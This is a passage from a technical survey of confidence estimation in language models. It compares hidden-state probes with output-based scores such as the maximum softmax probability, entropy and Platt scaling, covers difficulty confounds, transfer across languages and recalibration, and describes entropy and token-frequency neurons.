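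The probe has the better Brier score, but fitted entropy has the lower ECE. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the stable families, entropy misses 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe misses 71%. The probe's AUROC is also slightly inflated, because its layer was chosen as the best of 28 on the same families. Nine measurements together do worse than entropy alone, which suggests that 135 families are too few to fit even a modest number of inputs reliably.

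Mishra and colleagues point out that the probe's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Their probe beats a classifier that reads the model's written reasoning by 0.16, and a baseline that uses the words in the prompt by 0.11. Either margin would look convincing in a paper that left out fitted entropy. Their target may favour output-based measures because its labels come from changes in output probabilities, so the probe's advantage may differ when the target is correctness.

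*A Heckler in the Hidden State* found similarly small differences in code-generating models. Entropy did nearly as well as the probe in a diffusion model, which refines many tokens at once, and log-probability did slightly better than the probe in an ordinary model, which writes from left to right.

### Lower calibration error but a higher Brier score

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Platt-scaled output scores generally had lower ECEs than the probes, but a linear probe had the best Brier score. The study's purpose was to decide when to trust a model's answer and when to use a human's. Its questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning and the detection of deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems.

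The output scores were the model's stated confidence, the agreement among five sampled answers, the entropy of those answers, and one minus that entropy. The last two are interchangeable after Platt scaling because the fitted slope changes sign. None of the four scores is the MSP. The probes used Qwen3.5 9B's middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the finished answer.

When two predictors score the same answers, a lower calibration error with a higher Brier score generally means a higher refinement error. The Platt-scaled scores would then be accurate on average but worse at separating answers with different chances of being correct, and further recalibration would hardly help. The study didn't fit a predictor to Qwen's logits, so the difference could still come from information in other output scores.

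A low pooled ECE can also hide errors that cancel across datasets. Suppose every question in two equally large datasets gets a score of 0.70, but the model answers 85% of one dataset and 55% of the other correctly. The pooled ECE is zero, although the score is off by 0.15 on each dataset. Something like this happened with the two commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Recalibration lowered their pooled ECE, but their ECE within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18.

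The probe's scores were of limited use for choosing between Qwen's answers and the human raters' answers. A system that chose whichever answer had the higher confidence score was more accurate than both Qwen and the humans on only two of eight datasets. The study had no calibrated probe scores for one of the other six. This tests the probe only indirectly, because the result also depends on how well the humans' confidence predicts their accuracy.

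### An energy probe that reduces to the softmax margin

A score computed from internal activity need not contain anything new. Predictive coding networks, which are a different kind of network from language models, provide a clear case. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts that activity to reduce an *energy*, the sum of its prediction errors. With a softmax output, the energy for class $k$ is

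$$E_k = \sum_\ell \tfrac12 \lVert x_\ell - f_\ell(x_{\ell-1})\rVert^2 - \log p_k$$

where $x_\ell$ is the activity of hidden layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ computes the prediction from the layer before. An energy probe fixes the output to each class in turn, lets the hidden layers settle, and compares the energies. A much lower energy for one class than for the others counts as high confidence.

If the hidden layers start from an ordinary forward pass, every $x_\ell$ equals its prediction and the sum is zero. The energy is then just $-\log p_k$. Settling lowers it by some amount $\delta_k$, so the difference in energy between the runner-up and the top class is

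$$E_2 - E_1 = \log\frac{p_1}{p_2} + (\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

The first term is the difference between the two largest logits, a version of the top-two margin. The energy probe can improve on this margin only if the second term carries extra information about correctness. If that term is unrelated to correctness, the probe is just the margin plus noise, even though computing it involves every layer. An ordinary linear probe on a middle layer doesn't split into these two terms by construction, so the result doesn't carry over to language models. It does show that a probe's access to internal activity isn't evidence that it has extra information.

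### The case for extra information in the hidden state

The best evidence that probes use information the MSP lacks comes from how well they rank answers. Applying an increasing function to the MSP preserves its ranking, so it would leave Qwen3 8B's AUROC at 0.650. The probe reached 0.827 without the MSP as an input. The network of Eusebi and colleagues also beat the raw MSP on 44 of 45 pairs without receiving it. Their results within MSP bins support the same conclusion with a different method.

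The MSP measures how strongly the final logits favour one option. Probes may improve on it because middle layers could contain signs of difficulty or conflict that don't reach those logits, and a probe trained on correctness can use them. In Kirin's experiments, hidden states improved predictions that already used token confidence and solution length, which is closer to the right test than a comparison with the MSP alone.

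### The case for the output distribution

The output could still be as informative about confidence as the hidden states, because the studies that found large gains compared probes with only part of the information in the output. Four-option questions provide at least three independent probability ratios, but Eusebi and colleagues compare their probe with only one number computed from them. The full vocabulary provides far more ratios. The complete logits would normally contain everything that a probe on the normalized final state uses.

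The results across studies also fit the view that a large gain from a probe indicates a poor choice of output score. When the MSP ranks answers well, as it does for Llama and Ministral, the probe adds a few thousandths. When Mishra and colleagues fitted a simple output score to the same labels as the probe, the probe's clear advantage disappeared. For the larger models of Roy and colleagues, even an untrained output score beat the probe.

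This argument is too strong if it depends on an untested baseline succeeding. Nobody has shown that a predictor using the entropy, margin and logits of Qwen3 8B would reach an AUROC of 0.827. The evidence shows that the MSP alone is sometimes inadequate, but not how much of the remaining gap a better output predictor would close.

### Why the results differ

In the results of Dakhmouche and colleagues, the probe's improvement over the MSP varies across models mainly because the MSP's AUROC does. The MSP's AUROC ranges from 0.650 to 0.809, while the probe's ranges from 0.765 to 0.827. Four models are too few to separate the effect of post-training from the effects of the prompt, numerical precision or model family.

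Eusebi and colleagues keep the models and the type of probe constant and vary the dataset. On HaluSum, the trajectory probe lowers the AURC by 32% to 67%, depending on the model. On CosmosQA, the change ranges from a 5% increase to a 43% reduction, and on MMLU from a 2% increase to a 43% reduction. Since these are relative changes, a high initial AURC alone doesn't explain the difference between datasets. One possible cause is that the models are biased toward a particular answer letter when the options are long, which would raise the MSP without improving the answer. A fitted output baseline that includes the chosen letter and its logit could detect this.

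On TriviaQA, Roy and colleagues' probe scored 0.671 with Qwen2.5 7B, and Dakhmouche and colleagues' probe scored 0.896 with Qwen3 8B. Roy and colleagues used hidden states from before the answer or early in it, while Dakhmouche and colleagues used activations from when the model answered and then judged the answer. Kale found that moving the probe to after the answer can help, but the gain on factual questions was only 0.060. The larger gap between the two TriviaQA scores probably also reflects the different models, Roy and colleagues' small training set and how each study graded answers.

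Position also affects the output score. The MSP and the hidden state at the last prompt token come from the same point in generation, so they can be compared directly. The answer probability that Roy and colleagues used covers every token of the answer, so it reflects information that a probe on a hidden state from before the answer couldn't have had.

**The baseline.** Each study tests a different part of the ladder:

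| Study | Output scores in the comparison | Combined predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Raw and recalibrated MSP | Probe plus MSP |
| Eusebi and colleagues | Raw MSP | Trajectory features plus MSP |
| Roy and colleagues | Raw answer probability and token entropy | None |
| Mishra and colleagues | Fitted entropy; nine fitted measurements | Hidden states plus the nine measurements |
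| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | Platt-scaled stated confidence and scores from sampled answers | None with the probe |

No study in the table trains a decoder on many individual logits. Only Mishra and colleagues test whether hidden states improve a predictor that already uses several output measurements, and they predict sensitivity to irrelevant details.

Papers could reach different conclusions from the same experiment depending on which metric they report and whether they recalibrate. Llama 3.1 8B's probe is far better than the raw MSP on ECE but slightly worse on AUROC, and it is also slightly worse on ECE once both are recalibrated. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* similarly reports conflicting results on ECE and Brier score.

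### Which gaps scalar recalibration can explain

Recalibrating a single score can explain a difference in ECE, and part of a difference in Brier score or log loss. It can't explain better ranking by a probe if the function is strictly increasing. Applied to the main results, this gives:

| Result | Can recalibration of the output score explain it? |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: ECE of 0.029 for the probe and 0.124 for the raw MSP | Yes. Isotonic regression lowers the MSP's ECE to 0.022. |
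| Qwen3 8B: AUROC of 0.827 for the probe and 0.650 for the MSP | No, but other output scores might close some of the gap. |
| Lower AURC than the MSP on 41 of 45 pairs | No, unless the function changes the order of the answers. |
| Better ranking among answers with nearly equal MSP | No, apart from the variation within each bin. |
| Best Brier score for a linear probe despite the lower ECE of Platt-scaled scores | No. These scores have already been recalibrated. |
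| Physics problems: AUROC of 0.760 for the probe and 0.727 for fitted entropy | No, but the difference may be due to chance. |

A Platt curve with a negative slope is one of two exceptions to the rule about ranking that matter for these experiments. It reverses the ranking, which helps if the MSP ranks answers worse than chance. This might apply to some of the pairs with the highest AURC, such as Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, but checking requires the model's accuracy as well as the AURC.

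Temperature scaling is the other exception. All five datasets that Eusebi and colleagues use have four options per question, so a fitted temperature could change which questions have the highest MSP. Neither they nor Dakhmouche and colleagues report temperature-scaled MSP as a baseline, although it needs only the four saved logits for each question and one fitted temperature.

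## Checking for question difficulty, surface cues and failure to transfer

A probe can beat every predictor fitted to the model's output and still not detect the model's doubt about its answer. It may have learned that the model does badly on chemistry, that long answers are often wrong, or that numerical answers are wrong more often than names. These patterns do help predict correctness, so a probe that relies on them can have an excellent Brier score. But it can't pick the right answer out of several to the same question, and it may fail when the topics change.

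### What a topic detector can achieve

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 chemistry questions, 20 of them correctly. A classifier that recognizes only the topic gives every history answer a confidence of 0.90 and every chemistry answer 0.20. The 110 correct and 90 wrong answers make 9,900 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The classifier ranks the 7,200 pairs with a correct history answer and a wrong chemistry answer correctly, ranks 200 incorrectly, and gives equal scores in the other 2,500. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900, or 0.854, and its ECE is zero.

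Compare it with an output score that is high for 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, in both topics.

| Predictor | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within each topic |
|---|---|---|
| Topic detector | 0.854 | 0.500 |
| Output score | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Both together | 0.904 | 0.700 |

Adding the topic detector to the output score raises the AUROC by 0.204. In the sequence of fitted models, this would look like a large contribution from the hidden state, although the probe has extracted only the question's subject from it. The topic detector is good enough for deciding to send all chemistry questions to an expert, but it can't help decide which chemistry answers to trust.

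### Repeated attempts at one task

The most extreme topic detector uses only the identity of the question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent tries to fix two software bugs ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that assigns each bug its observed failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 attempts but 0.500 on the attempts at either bug alone.

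They split the pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts come from the same task and model. In the example with two bugs, $w$ is 0.18. In the benchmarks they studied, it is below 0.0007, so how well a monitor compares attempts at the same task has almost no effect on its pooled AUROC. On about 80,000 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only the failure rate of other attempts at the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that, early in a run, hidden-state probes also separate successful from failed attempts only weakly.

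A small $w$ doesn't prove that a high pooled AUROC comes from difficulty. The output score in the table of topics has an AUROC of 0.70 both between and within topics, because it depends on each answer. The pooled AUROC can't distinguish a score like this from one that tracks only difficulty. The predictor with an AUROC of 0.945 also had an unusual advantage, since it used the outcomes of other attempts at the task. A classifier given only the bug description and the software project's name reached 0.598 on the same runs.

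### A text-only classifier on the same split

To test whether a probe relies on surface cues, a researcher can train a text-only classifier on the question and whatever part of the answer precedes the probe's token position. This classifier uses the same labels, the same split by question and the same validation set for tuning as the probe. The researcher computes an uncertainty interval for the difference in AUROC between the two, then checks whether adding the probe's score to the text classifier's inputs improves its predictions.

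The result depends heavily on how well the competing method reads its input. Kirin tested this on synthetic logic questions, using hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. It excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion, because the probe could otherwise have been checking a finished answer. An earlier test had used everything up to the final answer line, and on one set of questions, 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line.

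| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reading the text | 0.552 |
| Word frequencies in the text | 0.641 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large reading the text | 0.770 |

The probe's advantage over word frequencies disappears when it is compared with DeBERTa, a small language model built for classification. A comparison with word frequencies alone would have suggested that the hidden states contain much more than the text does. However, DeBERTa's result is sensitive to how responses are labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer in it instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

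A classifier that uses only word counts and length tests whether the probe's results could come from shallow cues, while a fine-tuned language model that reads only the text tests whether access to the original model's hidden states is needed at all. If the fine-tuned model matches the probe, that doesn't show that the probe uses shallow cues. The text and the original model's weights together determine the hidden states, so a sufficiently good reader of the text could in principle work out anything the probe detects.

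The choice of classifier for the text baseline can determine whether a probe passes the comparison, even when the text features stay the same. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used boosted decision trees as its text baseline, and the probe's lead over them was below the study's minimum margin of 0.05. A logistic regression on the same eleven text features reached an AUROC of only 0.755 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.738 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The probe would have led that baseline by 0.059 and 0.071, enough to pass. Adding the probe's score to the decision trees' inputs raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe did add information that these text features lacked.

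### Removing length, format and difficulty

Another check subtracts what a few measured variables can predict from the probe's score. The researcher records the length of each answer, its format and the difficulty of the question, and calls these variables $z$. A linear regression then predicts the probe's log-odds from $z$, and the AUROC is computed from the remainder:

$$r = \log\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} - (\gamma_0 + \gamma^\top z)$$

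The reasoning-failure study removed five variables in this way: reasoning length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger one, so these variables account for some, but not all, of the probe's ranking ability.

It would be wrong to conclude that exactly 0.085 of the smaller model's AUROC came from surface cues, because subtraction can remove too much. Take the combined predictor from the table of topics and subtract each topic's average log-odds. Its AUROC over all answers drops from 0.904 to 0.552, although it still ranks answers within each topic at 0.700. History answers have a higher average output score because more of them are correct. The subtraction removes that difference from the scores, while the history answers are still correct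 more often. (It can also remove too little, since a linear regression misses curved relationships.)

Comparing predictors 7 and 5 on the ladder avoids this problem if both also receive the control variables. Kirin made this comparison on another 1,164 logic questions. The baseline included six facts about each question, such as the number of steps in its proof and the length of the prompt.

| Predictor | AUROC |
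|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The hidden states seem to add 0.153 over the log-probabilities alone. They add 0.053 when the baseline also includes six facts about the question, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. That interval barely includes zero, and when Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of dividing the questions into folds, it excluded zero in 16 of them. The baseline was stricter than anything available in practice, because one of the six facts was which option was correct. Kirin included that fact because the hidden states encode it.

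Kirin's earlier versions built the combined predictor by compressing 24,576 hidden-state entries together with a handful of surface features, which left the surface features with 0.011% of the weight. As a result, the combined predictor scored the same as the hidden states alone. The gains of 0.141 and 0.095 on logic questions, reported in the section on the ladder, came from that design, so they measure how far the hidden states beat the baseline, not how much they add to it. Compressing only the hidden states and then attaching the surface features solves the problem.

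### Comparing answers to the same question

Difficulty can't help a probe to choose between two answers to one question. The researcher samples about ten answers per question and keeps the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. The next step is to compute the AUROC $A_q$ for each of these questions and average the results, weighting each question by its number of pairs:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_q n_q^{+}\, n_q^{-}\, A_q}{\sum_q n_q^{+}\, n_q^{-}}$$

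where $n_q^{+}$ and $n_q^{-}$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. A question with five of each has 25 pairs and counts almost three times as much as one with nine correct answers and one wrong one.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* includes this test for the probe that was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. "Answer frequency" scores each answer by how many of the ten samples match it.

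| Dataset | Probe, all answers | Probe, same question | Answer frequency, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

Over all four datasets, the within-question AUROC is 0.650 for the probe and 0.637 for answer frequency. For Ministral-3-8B, answer frequency is slightly better, at 0.669 against 0.637 for the probe. Accordingly, picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. Most of the useful information in the probe's scores was about the question rather than the individual answer. This fits the results when Qwen was trained to state those scores. Giving all answers to a question their average probe score, instead of individual scores, lowered the trained model's ECE outside TriviaQA from 0.113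 to 0.099.

A probe that responds to the question might recognize obscure topics that any reader would expect to be hard, or it might detect that this particular model doesn't know this particular fact. The second signal is close to what Kadavath and colleagues called P(IK), and most people would count it as a form of confidence. A within-question test removes both signals, but a text-only classifier can help tell them apart, as can questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. A detector of generally hard questions would make the same prediction for both models, while a probe that detects a model's own knowledge should give a higher score to the model that is right.

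Kirin's probe did better within questions than across them. On 73 held-out pairs of answers to the same logic question, it scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline using log-probabilities and question features. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but a classifier using word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. Kirin then looked at when each response first stated its final answer. The wrong response did so earlier in 185 of 237 pairs, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of these, compared with 52% of the other 52 pairs. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was reaching a conclusion too early, which is a useful sign of error but is also visible in the text.

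The effect didn't clearly reappear elsewhere. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on grade-school mathematics, and in 57% on the logic questions with a closely related model. Both intervals include 50%. In the mathematics experiment, the timing of the answer barely differed between correct and wrong responses, so the cue that probably helped on logic wasn't available.

### Detecting an error and predicting a wrong answer

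A probe may detect something that should affect whether an answer is correct and still not predict correctness. Goel and colleagues built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A linear probe then used the hidden states to classify whether the context contained a wrong answer. Its best AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.997 in all five model variants.

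Two controls support this result. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Training the probe on four kinds of error and testing it on the fifth still gave AUROCs above 0.91 for every model and every kind of error, so the probe had not just learned to recognize particular kinds of error.

The same probe predicted failures at about chance level, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. A trace counted as a failure if the model's final answer was wrong with the corrupted step and right without it. The probe fires on almost every corrupted trace, so its score hardly distinguishes the traces where the model recovers from those where it doesn't.

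This is good evidence against using a corruption detector as a failure predictor, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contain no information about failure. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption, not to predict failure. There were also few failures. The standard models answered only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems correctly, and only those problems could count as failures. A problem the model got wrong in both versions didn't count, so the target also differs from ordinary correctness.

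A probe that predicts wrong answers may still detect some kinds of error much less often than others. The reasoning-failure study restarted each wrong solution from many intermediate points to test whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, which the study calls near misses, it could do so from every tested point. In others, a single step ruined every attempt that restarted after it. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model was well calibrated overall, but it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the near misses and 81% of the solutions ruined by one step. It was therefore least likely to flag the errors that the model could not repair by continuing from the end of the solution.

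In comparisons of a ruined solution with a near miss, the original probe gave the ruined one the higher score 76% of the time. Another probe read the same layers but had different labels and training settings, and it did so 40% of the time, so the order doesn't reflect the hidden states alone. The study also trained a probe for the smaller model to find the fatal step. It came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always pointed to the same fraction of the way through the solution.

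### Transfer to other tasks and languages

A surface cue usually works only on the tasks where it was found, so testing on new tasks is another way to expose one. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues found that linear probes for correct answers had very different weights when trained on different tasks and transferred poorly between them. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem when they moved it from trivia to passage completion.

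Different weights alone don't prove that the tasks use different signals, because the entries of a hidden state are correlated and two quite different weight vectors can give similar scores. A probe can also transfer badly because it is a noisy estimate of a direction that both tasks share. Kirin found what looks like such a case when comparing the looped model's four passes through its layers. A probe for ranking candidate answers, trained on the first pass, lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy on the fourth. But at two of the three layers tested, a probe trained on the fourth pass worked on the first about as well as one trained on the first. Testing transfer in both directions can therefore show whether a probe transfers badly because its training signal was weak or because the tasks use different signals.

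Transfer between languages is a cleaner test than transfer between tasks because the same questions exist in every language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on answers to French questions and applied it to five other languages without new labels. The table shows Qwen3 8B's results on open-ended questions, using the hidden state at the end of the answer. The columns for each language's own probe are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

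| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Polish | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

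A probe that had only learned French words or phrasing could hardly rank Russian answers this well. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. The table fits this only loosely. The French probe ranks Russian answers better than English ones, and its ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.20 in Spanish, where the model is exactly as accurate as in French. They base the claim about calibration on all pairs of the six languages, but differences in accuracy clearly don't fully explain the changes in calibration.

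The probe's advantage over the output is also smaller than it looks. The length-adjusted probability of the answer, which needs no labels, had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese. It matched the French probe in Spanish and Russian and was far better in Japanese. Its ECE was between 0.56 and 0.62 in these languages, but before any recalibration.

A probe can still rank answers well on a new task even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated there. The self-distillation study applied its TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The probe ranked the answers with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.638 for the model's stated confidence. But Qwen answered 94.4% of the problems correctly, and the probe's scores were far too low, with an ECE of 0.398. Its Brier score was 0.236, much worse than the 0.053 from always predicting 0.944.

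### When to refit the scale and when to retrain

The simplest shift changes only how often the model is right. Suppose correct answers get the same range of probe scores as before, and so do wrong ones, but accuracy changes from $A$ to $A'$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of every score then change by the same amount:

$$\log\frac{\hat{c}'}{1-\hat{c}'} = \log\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} + \log\frac{A'}{1-A'} - \log\frac{A}{1-A}$$

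If accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by 1.39. Subtracting 1.39 from the log-odds of each score changes a score of 0.80 to 0.50 and a score of 0.95 to 0.83. In this case a researcher needs only an estimate of the new accuracy to make the correction, which is equivalent to refitting the offset $b$ in Platt scaling and leaving the slope $a$ at 1.

The MATH-500 result can't be a shift of this kind, because the probe's average score fell while accuracy rose. When accuracy rises and nothing else changes, more answers get the high scores typical of correct answers, so the average should rise too. On TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy was 0.73, the well-calibrated probe's average score must have been close to 0.73. On MATH-500, the reported accuracy and ECE imply an average between about 0.55 and 0.66. The mathematics problems must therefore have changed the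 hidden states in a way that lowered the probe's output. A new Platt fit with both a slope and an offset could still correct this shift, whatever its cause, as long as correct answers still tend to score higher than incorrect ones and the new chance of being correct is a roughly logistic function of the old score.

Such a fit needs few labels. If the logistic curve has the right shape, fitting $k$ parameters to $n$ labelled answers raises the expected log loss on new answers by about

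$$\frac{k}{2n}$$

above that of the best possible curve. With two parameters, the cost is about 0.01 nats for 100 labels and 0.002 for 500. The formula is too optimistic when one outcome is rare. At the accuracy on MATH-500, 100 labels would include only about six wrong answers, which is too few to estimate a slope. A few hundred questions are a reasonable target when both outcomes are common, and more when either is rare.

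With about 100 labels or fewer, it is often safer to fit the offset alone. Its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\overline{\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})}}}$$

where the bar denotes an average over answers. If that average is 0.15, then 100 labels give a standard error of 0.26 in log-odds, which would move a score of 0.80 by about 0.04. When a system serves several languages or subjects, each may need its own offset.

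Refitting the Platt curve can't improve how the probe ranks answers. In Russian, the French probe already ranks answers as well as a probe trained on Russian, so a new curve might correct most of the problem. In Japanese, refitting would leave the French probe's AUROC at 0.64, while a probe trained on Japanese reaches 0.87. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest recalibration as a next step but don't test it.

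Retraining takes many more labels. By the same formula, a linear probe with 4,097 parameters and no penalty would need about 200,000 labels to keep the added loss at 0.01 nats. In practice, penalizing large weights reduces this to thousands. A researcher with only a few hundred labels can instead penalize distance from the old weights, so the probe changes only where the new data clearly support it.

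The output score's AUROC on the same labels is worth computing before retraining. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.81 on Japanese answers without any training. With a few hundred Japanese labels, recalibrating that score would probably work better than trying to fix the French probe.

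## How the network represents and adjusts its confidence

A probe on a middle layer and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) estimate confidence in the same answer at different depths of the network. The layers between them can raise or lower the MSP without changing which token is most likely. In several open models, researchers have traced part of this adjustment to individual neurons in the last layer. Other researchers have altered hidden states and recorded how the model's stated confidence changes, which tests whether the model uses the information a probe can decode.

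### Changing the entropy without changing the answer

A feed-forward layer computes thousands of numbers, called *neurons*, from the hidden state. The layer multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by the neuron's current value, its activation, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the last layer, a typical neuron's vector directly raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. *Entropy neurons* instead affect the logits through the final normalization.

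Take the final hidden state after the normalization has subtracted its mean, and split it into two perpendicular parts. The part $r$ is what the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns into logits. The part $n$ lies in directions that the matrix almost ignores. The normalization divides both parts by the length of the whole vector, so the logits are

$$z \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U\, r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

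where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. A neuron that adds to $n$ hardly affects the numerator but increases the denominator, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose $r$ has length 12 and $n$ has length 9, so the whole vector has length 15. If an entropy neuron increases the length of $n$ to 16, the whole vector's length becomes 20 and every logit shrinks to 15/20, or 0.75, of its previous value. The logits 4, 2, 2 and 1 from the question about nitrogen become 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75. The MSP falls from 0.76 to 0.64 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.02 nats, but the model still picks A.

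This has the same effect as a temperature of 1.33, except that the network sets a new temperature at every token. (In models whose final normalization adds a learned offset, such as GPT-2, the offset's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink, so two tokens with nearly equal logits can change places.)

### Finding entropy neurons and testing them

Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons with large output vectors but little direct effect on the logits, and Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons affect the output. The paper starts from the fact that training penalizes large weights, so an output vector should stay large only if it is useful. Yet these vectors change all the logits by nearly the same amount, which the softmax cancels.

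GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps a 768-dimensional hidden state to scores for 50,257 tokens. The matrix scales about a dozen directions in the hidden state by almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

To test whether the normalization transmits their effect, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, a procedure called *mean ablation*, and measured the average absolute change in the next-token loss. They called this the total effect. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the normalization's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The share that passes through the normalization is

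$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the last layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects were nearly the same for the random neurons, but for some entropy neurons the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The share is about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. One possible reason for the difference is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off activations. When Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had a clearer set of directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. They didn't test whether dropout also produces more entropy neurons.

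### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token as often as it occurs in ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M moves closer to these frequencies as its entropy rises. They also found neurons, which they named *token-frequency neurons*, that directly control how close the output is to these frequencies.

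Let $f_i$ be the frequency of token $i$ in the training text. A token-frequency neuron adds a multiple $a$ of the log frequencies to the logits, along with other, usually smaller changes. The new probabilities are then

$$p_i' \propto p_i\, f_i^{\,a}$$

If one token is 100 times as common as another and $a$ is 0.5, the odds between them change by a factor of 10. Unlike a change of temperature, this can make a different token the most probable.

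The ablation test is similar to the one for entropy neurons, but instead of the divisor, it restores the logits' component along the log frequencies. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, that component accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest token-frequency neurons. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons changed the distance from word frequencies much more than token-frequency neurons did.

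One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence and brings the output closer to token frequencies by making common tokens less likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this works because the model usually predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

The next-token loss explains why a network would learn to lower its confidence. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each. A temperature of 1.53 changes these to 0.90 and 0.01. If the top token is correct, the loss increases by 0.095 nats. If one of the other ten is correct, the loss falls by 2.30 nats. The change lowers the average loss whenever the top token is wrong more than 4% of the time.

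Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by capping its activation at its average and comparing the loss on each token before and after. With the neuron fully active, the loss was slightly higher on correct predictions and much lower on confident mistakes. In one example, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation reduces the resulting loss.

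Neuron 2378 is especially active when text repeats. Attention heads called *induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so the model becomes very confident during a repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Limiting the neuron's activation lowered the entropy during the copy by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated strings of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

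Further ablations linked the neuron to the induction heads. Its activation averaged about 9 during the copy, but fell to about 4 when the strongest induction head was forced to attend to the first token of the text, which effectively switches the head off. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetitions left the activation at about 8. The neuron therefore responds mainly to a general signal that a repetition is under way, and much less to which token the head copies. Adding the same average output before the repetition began had little effect, so other components must also contribute to the signal.

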